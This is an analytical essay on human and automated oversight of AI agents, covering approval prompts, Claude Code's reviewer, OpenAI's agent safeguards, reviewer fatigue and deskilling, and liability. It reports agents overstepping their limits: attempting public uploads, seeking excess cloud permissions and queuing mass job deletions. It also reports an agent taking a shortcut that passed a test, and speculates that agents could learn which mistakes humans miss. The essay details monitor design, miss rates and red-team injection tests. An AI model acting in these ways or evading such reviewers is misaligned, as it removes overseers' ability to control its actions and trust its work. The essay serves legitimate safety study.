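Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The agent can read the code, edit it and run tests in a sandbox without asking for approval. The developer then reads the changes and can throw them away if they are wrong.

The risk of other steps depends on details that the command's name doesn't reveal. Deleting a temporary file the agent made a minute ago is harmless, but deleting a file that existed before the agent started may destroy someone's work. A rule that allowed or banned all deletions would get one of these cases wrong. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code may by default delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the same session, but the reviewer blocks commands on a shared cluster that could affect other people's jobs.

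The fix might also require a change to the shop's live database. A person should approve that change, since it could affect every customer and may be hard to reverse. The developer is much more likely to read the approval prompt if it is the only one in the task than if it comes after 60 others.

Reading files also carries some risk, because a file can contain private data or instructions planted to mislead the agent. Claude Code now prompts the user for approval the first time an agent in auto mode uses its file tools to read outside the project folders, and the user's answer can apply to later reads.

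### An agent that sends email and buys things

A personal agent has fewer ways to confine its effects, because emails and purchases are meant to affect someone else. OpenAI has relied heavily on asking the user. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent trained to ask for confirmation before it finalises actions that affect the outside world, such as making a purchase or sending an email.

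In tests, the agent asked for approval in 91% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI says the true rate was higher, because many apparent failures were errors in the test. The rate was 100% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

These figures measure how often the agent asks for approval, but the user still has to notice the mistake. If an agent asks for approval on 91% of wrong actions and the user blocks 59.6% of those, as people did in Yan's experiment, together they stop only 54% of wrong actions. If the agent asked every time, the total would rise only to 59.6%, so most of the remaining failures come from the approval prompt and the person reading it.

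OpenAI also trained this agent to refuse some tasks outright. It refused 97% of disallowed tasks, such as gambling, and 89% of high-stakes tasks, such as transfers between accounts. An earlier OpenAI agent, a version of Operator, had refused 98% of the high-stakes tasks. Newer models have replaced both, but the drop shows that training alone is a weak way to enforce a ban, because a new model can be worse at refusing than the old one. Denying an agent access to a bank account prevents it from transferring money from that account.

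OpenAI's current products give users more choice. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for apps that a user connects, such as an email account:

- Always ask, even before reading.
- Read freely, but ask before making changes.
- Take low-risk actions freely. Riskier ones may need confirmation, or ChatGPT may refuse them.
- Take all supported actions without asking.

OpenAI's examples of actions that may need extra review include sending a message, deleting a record, changing who has access to something, spending money and sharing sensitive personal information. OpenAI describes these as actions that can affect another service, expose sensitive information or be difficult to undo, which matches the features of the Replit and Anthropic incidents well. The prompt doesn't offer an "Always allow" button for actions that need additional safety review, so a tired user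 can't permanently remove the check where it is most needed.

OpenAI's newest personal agents, called dots, keep working while the user is away, whereas the 2025 agent paused on sensitive websites if the user left the conversation. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users set and a separate check before a dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user has to answer only when the dot finds a price drop, however often it looks.

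The rules for purchases are the strictest. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system, launched in November, that requires a security check for every purchase and never gives the agent the card details. The user reviews the items and total, chooses a card and approves with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Steele, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

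Withholding the card details confines the agent even if the user is careless. The fingerprint shows that the cardholder approved the purchase, but people can press a sensor as automatically as they click a button.

Asking about every purchase may also be excessive. At the earlier cost of $0.33 per check, if the user catches 60% of mistakes and the agent buys the wrong thing once in 200 purchases, a check is worthwhile only for purchases above about $110. The threshold is higher if the user can return the item. Once an agent has a good record, it would therefore make sense to require the user's approval only above a spending limit and send smaller purchases to an automatic reviewer. Steele reports that OpenAI aims to give agents more control over time.

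Messages may be harder to leave to automatic checks, because a mistake can do more than financial harm. Two of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed let auto mode handle nearly all their coding but kept control of messages. One, at the self-driving company Nuro, reads each code review the agent writes for a colleague before it goes out. The other, at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages.

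### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, the automatic review in Claude Code, follows a similar sorting rule. Anthropic described three tiers when it introduced the design in March 2026:

| Tier | Actions | Check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reading and searching, plus specific commands the user has allowed | None |
| 2 | Edits to files inside the project | None beforehand, since version control keeps the old version |
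| 3 | Everything else, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere | A separate model reviews each action |

Users can add rules that always block a command or always require their approval. Auto mode suspends permissions broad enough to allow any code to run, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because they could let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer.

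The reviewer judges what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer checks the script's contents. The reviewer treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so the question "can we fix this?" doesn't authorise changes.

Anthropic reports three incidents that the reviewer prevented inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Another needed read-only access to billing data but requested full control of the cloud account. A third tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs.

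The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic withholds these so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that a bad action is fine. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, because attackers can plant instructions there. A separate scan checks those contents for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

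Hiding this material makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent tries to delete "job abc123" and the user never mentioned it, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found the name in a list or made it up. But Anthropic tested a version with nothing hidden, and it was worse at catching agents that overstepped.

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Automatic review resumes when the user approves the action it asked about.

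The two limits detect different problems. At the false block rate Anthropic reported in March, 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless requests before it reached 20 false blocks. Three blocks in a row would almost never happen by chance, so they suggest that the agent keeps trying to get the same thing done, or that the reviewer hasn't been given the information that a server belongs to the user's own company.

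### Ten thousand actions

The 0.4% comes from 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's employees were using. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and the reviewer allowed 17% of them.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions that would each trigger an approval prompt in manual mode, and 10 of them are dangerous. The reviewer would wrongly block about 40 of the 9,990 harmless actions (0.4%) and catch about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones (83%). Users who caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, like the testers in Anthropic's experiment, would stop 1 or 2.

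| | Automatic reviewer | Inattentive users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts to answer | Few | 10,000 |
| Time, at 20 seconds per prompt | Little | 56 hours |
| Dangerous actions stopped | About 8 | 1 or 2 |
| Harmless actions blocked | About 40 | Not known |

About five in six of the reviewer's blocks would be mistaken. That error rate would be intolerable if every block interrupted a person, but the agent usually responds to a block by trying another approach.

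Anthropic reached this balance by reviewing actions in two stages. A quick filter gives a yes or no on every tier 3 action, and a slower stage reasons about the ones it flags. In this example, the filter alone would catch about 9 dangerous actions but also block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would miss about one more dangerous action but block about 800 fewer harmless ones.

The comparison is only rough because the rates come from different datasets. The 0.4% comes from ordinary work at one company, the 17% from real cases of overstepping, and the 13.6% from planted commands in a test environment. A later version of the reviewer caught 89% of those same planted commands, which would be about 9 in this example. The large gap between the reviewer and inattentive users therefore remains when both are measured on the same dataset.

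The 17% miss rate is uncertain for other reasons. With only 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic also found these actions because an employee refused them or something flagged them afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer may miss a larger share of those.

### What has changed since March

The reviewer now runs on a newer model by default, and Anthropic has given it more information, including whether the agent is about to send code to a public or private place. It should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site. To go ahead with one of these, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

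Anthropic hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the reviewer, improved it, and had Apollo test it again. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks in the second test that were new to Anthropic, the improved reviewer caught about half of those the earlier version would have missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. The attacks were artificial and designed to get past the reviewer, so the 7% can't replace the 17% in the example above.

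In another commissioned test, Trajectory Labs planted instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test provides little evidence about how well the reviewer works. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.8% with automatic review, which suggests that OpenAI's sandbox and reviewer together helped considerably. OpenAI has since released a new version.

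Anthropic's August announcement gives no new result for the 52 real actions and no new false block rate. It reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May included a block, and calls this evidence that the reviewer is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. With a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block even if the agent does nothing dangerous.

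OpenAI's reviewer does about as well on the company's own tests. Trębacz and colleagues report that it approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved, and caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. The two companies used different cases, so these results can't show which reviewer is better.

### Misses at scale and misread consent

A reviewer that misses 17% of dangerous actions will let many through if enough people use it. At the rate in the example, a million actions would include 1,000 dangerous ones, of which the reviewer would allow 170 and inattentive users would allow 864. The reviewer is much safer, but its mistakes may be more alike than people's, because different people overlook different things, while a weakness in one model affects every user who relies on it. Confinement is the best protection here because it limits the damage from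 actions that nobody recognises as dangerous.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

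Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. To clear a block, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. Permission normally covers one action. Anthropic hasn't said how much the stricter standard reduced the misses.

A user's prohibition can be lost in a long conversation. If a user says "don't push", the reviewer blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. But the reviewer finds the ban by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations, which can remove the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must not happen. Lemkin's freeze would have needed a similar rule.

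The reviewer is good at recognising danger and the user knows what they meant, so a better division of work would use both. When an action is clearly dangerous but it is unclear whether the user permitted it, the agent could ask a question such as "Delete these 14 branches from the shared server as well?" That would catch some of the misread cases, though the number of extra questions is unknown.

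### Who is watching, and who sets the rules?

Users also watch less when they get fewer prompts. The engineer at Nuro runs three or four sessions at once, and left one agent working from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. If the reviewer misses something at midnight, the damage can spread for five hours before anyone sees it. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, which is convenient unless the agent has misunderstood the task.

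The average tester in Anthropic's experiment looked at the prompts and still missed most of the danger. An unattended agent can be safe enough if it works in a sandbox and leaves its results for a person to review, as the Nuro agent did when it left proposed changes for the morning. One with access to live systems is much riskier.

The company selling an agent also decides what the agent may do without asking. This is a concern because the company benefits when the agent interrupts less, and it can change the rules. In March, Anthropic said its reviewer blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch. Its documentation now lists pushes to any branch of the current project, including the default one, as allowed, with some exceptions. There may be good reasons for this, since many developers who work alone routinely push to the main branch. But a team that read only the March description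 could be relying on a check that no longer exists.

Users can see the rules for which actions need approval and change many of them. Claude Code prints its full list of rules on request, and OpenAI has published the code for its reviewer. Administrators can add bans, but nobody can change the limits of three and 20 blocks. A company that sees thousands of incidents may choose better defaults than most users would. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules still approved most of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

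### When to review an action yourself

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Whether this helps depends on how carefully they check, because in manual mode the user replaces the automatic reviewer.

Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions affect live systems, and these include 5 of the 10 dangerous ones. The automatic reviewer would stop about 4.2 of the 5. A user who catches 90% would stop 4.5, but this would take 67 minutes of work. That costs about $190 for each additional dangerous action stopped, which is worth paying if one of them could wipe a $50,000 database. A user who catches 13.6% would stop only 0.7, so the company would be better off keeping the automatic reviewer.

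The switch improves safety only if the user catches more than 83%. Few people in the experiments came close to that, although someone who knows the system and sees only a handful of prompts could do much better. Developers could avoid this risk by keeping the automatic reviewer on and also asking the user, so that either could stop the action.

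## How do trust, attention and skill change with continued use?

Asking a person to approve an agent's riskiest actions works only if that person stays attentive and still knows enough to judge them. A user who tires during a long session may recover overnight, but months of working with agents could change how closely people check the work and how well they understand it.

### More freedom and more interruptions

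Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval prompts in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic published these figures in February, before it introduced automatic review, so no separate model was checking the agent's actions in place of the user.

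Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

Anthropic sees this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context, which partly supports this view.

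The figures also fit growing complacency. Experienced users interrupt 9% of turns, and The Decoder concluded that they give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Suppose the agent goes wrong in 6% of a new user's turns and 15% of an experienced user's. If every interruption corrected a mistake, the experienced user would interrupt nearly twice as often but catch 60% of mistakes, compared with the new user's 83%.

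Someone asked to approve each action can stop an agent by refusing the prompt instead of interrupting it, so the total number of interventions could fall while interruptions rise.

The most experienced users were also unusual. The data cover only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time the analysis was published had averaged about five a day. These users may have been confident with agents from the start.

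Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. That looks like earned trust, but Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so any mistakes it missed would not be counted. To distinguish better supervision from complacency, Anthropic would need to follow the same people over time, on tasks of similar difficulty, and measure what share of the agent's mistakes they stop and whether they do so before any damage.

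### Reviewers approve more of agents' code

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review code that agents submit to public software projects. They analysed 11,429 reviews from 2025 by 400 people who had each done at least ten, and put each person's reviews in order.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
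| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. Between the earlier and later halves of their reviews, 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Yu and colleagues checked three other explanations. One is that approval rose for everyone as the year went on, perhaps because agents improved. To test this, they fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, using both the date and the reviewer's experience to predict approval. Approval rose with experience for 65% of reviewers and with the date for only 46%. But the two effects are hard to separate, because a reviewer's experience and the date always increase together and the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews.

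Another possibility is that agents began to submit smaller changes, which are easier to approve. The median size stayed about the same.

Yu and colleagues found that the approval rate for agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient about all code, but the comparison uses monthly totals because only 26 reviewers had enough data to compare individually. Developers may also have started giving routine changes to agents and writing the difficult ones themselves, which could produce both trends.

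The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved. Developers updated the agents during 2025, and if the code got better, reviewers were right to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues argue that the 22% fall in comments points to less effort, since reviewers with justified trust would still inspect the code as closely. But reviewers also comment less when they find fewer problems. If approvals came with no comments and all other reviews got as many as before, the rise in approvals alone would cut comments by 20%. Some approvals include comments, so the real effect is probably smaller, but it could still explain much of the fall.

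The median time from submission to review also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suspect that the code waited longer in a queue, but nobody recorded how long reviewers spent reading it.

Tracking the bugs that developers later found in approved code would help show whether the extra trust was justified. It probably was if approvals rose but the share of approved changes with serious bugs did not.

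### Trust and fatigue in one sitting

In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) watched 13 people at an industry research lab correct plans for a group of AI agents. Each participant worked through eight questions, such as finding the average tuition at five universities, in a session lasting between 70 minutes and nearly three hours. They often recalculated numbers and inspected intermediate results early on, but as they tired and hurried to finish, they accepted answers that looked plausible.

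He and colleagues report that trust rose over the same period, from 3.62 to 5.54 out of 7, and call this a "trust-fatigue paradox". But the two scores measure different things. Before the tasks, participants rated whether they trusted information from language models to be accurate. Afterwards, they rated whether they had trusted two features, which merge or split steps in a plan, to make appropriate changes. The second score could therefore be higher even if no participant's trust had changed.

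The decline in checking is more believable, though it rests on the researchers' observations rather than a count of checks. If people did check less, they could have been tired or rushed rather than more trusting of the agent. In that case, a break would help them more than evidence of the agent's errors.

### Losing the skill to check

People who stop doing a job may lose the ability to judge it. Bainbridge (1983) made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* about industrial plants, where operators who had once controlled a process by hand now watched a computer do it. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. Operators usually take over because something has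 gone wrong, which is when they need the most skill.

Knowledge also fades. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on supervisors who had learned the work by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience.

Supervisors also need to know the current state of the process. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to step in during an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get the least practice.

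A developer could be in the same position after a year of letting an agent maintain a shop's checkout page. When the agent asks to repair the live database, the developer has to judge code they have never worked on. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, so many have had time to get out of practice.

Bainbridge did not measure how fast this happens. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that began using AI to point out possible growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the examinations they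 did without AI in the three months after.

The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, but a clear decline remained after adjusting for age and sex. Other differences between the periods could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed, but they are too rare for the study to rule out a moderate decline.

Three months also seems a very short time for doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may instead have come to rely on the software to point things out and begun to search less thoroughly. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes travelled less when they used such software.

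A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
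| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse afterwards than before.

Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have come to rely on the AI, because it did not help them find more polyps.

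In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided work. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called this a reassuring signal, though Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

In all of these studies, the doctors still did the examinations themselves. Someone who hands a whole task to an agent gets much less practice, so the loss of skill could be greater and harder to reverse.

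### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Good oversight takes attention, an up-to-date understanding of what the agent is doing, and skill in the work itself. They argue that using agents weakens all three, so people become less able to supervise as agents take on more work.

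They also describe a feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on people's feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. If a tired user approves a confident summary without checking it, and developers count this as success, training can favour summaries that are easy to approve, which leads users to check even less. An agent might also learn which mistakes people tend to miss.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent requires the user to authorize actions while following a plan with many steps. They say better tools are necessary, but no interface can make up for exhausting sessions or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work. They consider it unproven that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and point out that training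 on people's ratings can't fix the problem if the raters aren't paying attention.

A more serious problem is that the paper's argument combines changes that may have different causes and remedies. Rest may cure fatigue, and people who check less because a tool is helping them may return to their earlier habits when it is gone. Only a lasting loss of skill would make someone a worse supervisor in the long run, and the colonoscopy studies have produced conflicting evidence on whether that happens. The feedback loop is also a hypothesis, since the paper gives no example of an agent that became harder to oversee in this way.

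Human skill also matters less where machines check better than people do. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught far more of the planted commands than the testers did, so a company could lose some human skill and still be safer overall. But automatic review does not help with mistakes that only a person can recognise, such as a plan based on a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's concern is most convincing in those cases.

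### Planting mistakes for reviewers to find

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which is why many airports add fake ones. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns straight away that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more frequent and gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get. Screeners who fall below a monthly standard may have to take extra training.

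Employers could test people who supervise agents in the same way, using planted commands like those in Anthropic's experiment. The tests would have to resemble the mistakes agents make, because a reviewer who has practised on commands that delete files might still miss an email with the wrong attachment. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes experiments on this problem, including one on whether planted targets help people find targets that look different.

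Planted mistakes could also lead people to refuse more good actions. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely see targets also raise fewer false alarms, so making targets more common should increase both catches and false alarms. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling reviewers immediately that a mistake was planted should reduce this loss of trust, because they will know the agent did not make it.

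A few tests give only a rough estimate of one person's skill. If a reviewer catches 7 of 10 planted mistakes, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining results over many tests and using a large, representative set of threats. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could use for performance reviews, and that people may learn to do well on the measure without getting better at the job.

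### Rotating reviewers and auditing approvals

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers so that nobody reviews too much of the agents' code. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* says the EU already limits airport baggage screeners to 20 minutes at a time, although researchers know little about how performance changes over that period.

Nobody has shown that rotating reviewers helps with agents. Reviewers in Yu and colleagues' study approved less code at first, but they may have been rejecting good code because they did not yet know the agent. A new reviewer also has to learn the project, just as the operators Bainbridge described needed time to get to know the plant. Rotation therefore probably works best among people who already know the code.

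Yu and colleagues also suggest having someone recheck the work after a reviewer approves many changes in a row. Whether a long run is suspicious depends on how often people normally approve. If a reviewer approves 42% of changes, the chance of ten approvals in a row is about 1 in 5,000. But at the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts, a run of 50 approvals has a 22% chance even if the user reads every prompt.

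For approval prompts, it makes more sense to recheck a random sample of approved actions, with extra weight on those that could do serious harm, because the length of a run can't reveal what the reviewer is missing.

### Practising without AI

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Developers could similarly write some code themselves, or practise diagnosing failures without an agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend regular practice of this kind.

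The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that a little practice is enough. After the clinics introduced AI, doctors did 47% of the examinations in the study without it, and their detection rate in those examinations still fell. If AI caused the fall, doing nearly half the examinations unaided did not prevent it. Practice may need feedback to be useful, as Bainbridge argued, and a doctor who misses a growth usually doesn't find out.

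Practice also takes time that people may not want to give up. In METR's follow-up study, some developers held back tasks to avoid doing them without AI. An employer could start with the few skills people need when an agent fails, such as restoring a database from a backup, and test those skills on a copy of the database.

### Giving an agent more freedom as its record grows

Users could also let an agent do more without asking as it builds a good record. Many Claude Code users already do roughly this, but often without a clear idea of how good the record is.

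A short record without harm is weak evidence that harm is rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions are harmful, a user needs to see about 3,000 actions in a row without a harmful one, assuming the actions are similar and the user would notice any harm. If the user notices only 13.6% of harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, they need about 22,000 actions in a row with no harm noticed. Inattentive checking makes an agent's record look better than it is, so a user who wants to rely on the record should have someone check a smaller sample carefully.

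The record should also cover the kind of action the user wants to allow. Thousands of safe edits to project files are weak evidence that the agent can be trusted with a live database. A new model may behave differently, so users should check the agent again after an update.

It is sensible to let an agent start with actions the user can undo, then allow small purchases or routine messages, and leave large irreversible actions until last. After each step, someone should still check a random sample of the agent's work. Otherwise the record of checked work stops growing just as the agent gets more freedom, and the user may not notice if its work gets worse.

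## Who is responsible when the user approved the harmful action?

Suppose the bookkeeper clicks "approve" and the agent emails the raw invoice rows to the auditor. The click leaves a record that a person allowed the email. If the prompt showed only a recipient and the name report.csv, the bookkeeper had little chance to catch the problem and stop the email, but the record looks the same as it would after a careful decision. People miss many of the dangerous actions they are asked to approve, so a user can end up with most of the blame for an action they had little control over.

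### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system can end up taking the blame when it fails, even if they had little control over it. Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away, but the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. They couldn't directly read the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with filters. Two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline.

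Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that focusing on them hides the part played by designers, managers and regulators. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a medical example, in which a chatbot recommends medicines that a patient should not take and the blame falls on the nurse who was supposed to catch the mistake.

A user who approves a one-line request to run a setup script, with no practical way to see what the script does, is in a moral crumple zone. The term doesn't fit a user who sees the raw invoice rows in the prompt and sends them anyway, because that user had real control and deserves much of the blame.

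An AI system can't pay damages, so a court has to assign its share of the fault to people or companies. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in cases of accidental harm involving AI. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company offering the AI and the AI itself, and 36% assigned some to the AI. They were then told that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again. Blame shifted to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where they had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

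That range is too wide to show how common the shift is, and the experiment didn't test whether a user's approval makes the shift larger. But the experiment suggests that not all the blame people first place on an AI system goes to the company behind it.

The amount each party pays also depends on the legal rule. Suppose the leaked rows cost a supplier $100,000, and a jury puts 30% of the fault on the bookkeeper's firm and 70% on the agent's developer. Under *proportionate liability*, the firm owes $30,000. Under *joint and several liability*, the supplier can collect the full $100,000 from either company. Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. This would protect the supplier, but a careless user could owe the whole amount.

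### What a person needs to oversee an agent

When OpenAI announced its ChatGPT agent in 2025, it told users "you're always in control". *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, argues that such promises make users responsible for safety without giving them the means to ensure it.

Their case studies come from a computational biology laboratory where researchers test agents on ordinary lab tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The lab's method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the test. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked.

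Another risk is moving data between two programming languages when one counts from zero and the other from one. If an agent overlooks the difference, every label shifts by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment in the fly's movement.

Passi and Singh identify four parts of effective oversight. The last column applies them to the invoice task.

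| Part | What the user needs | Invoice task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | To understand what the agent can do and how it fails | Know that a vendor's note can contain planted instructions |
| Observation | To see and interpret what the agent is doing | See that report.csv contains raw rows |
| Control | To limit the agent's tools, data and actions | Block attachments to people outside the firm |
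| Timely intervention | To stop or correct the agent before it does harm | Refuse the email before the agent sends it |

An approval prompt mainly provides the fourth, which is of little use without the others. Passi and Singh suggest that developers often start with such a prompt because it is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

One proposal would have builders, deployers and users share the work of oversight. Builders would let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, and provide clear controls for limiting the agent. Deployers, the organisations that bring agents into their work, would give reviewers time, training and authority to stop an agent. Before anything goes wrong, they would also secure access to logs and the right to an independent review. Users would still supervise agents, but would not be responsible for overseeing those that were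 not designed for oversight.

The laboratory cases are good evidence that experts can miss an error when the result looks plausible. They are weaker evidence about who should be liable, because the team was testing agents and mostly examined the agents' work afterwards. None of the cases involved a user who had approved an action that harmed someone else.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

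- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

The list largely overlaps with Passi and Singh's four parts, but the duty on automation bias is weak. The Act requires providers to enable *awareness* of the bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025). Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors who followed ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses had completed 20 hours of AI training. Article 14 also doesn't set a minimum share of errors that human overseers must catch.

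Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. But neither article settles who is liable if a well-trained overseer approves a harmful action.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

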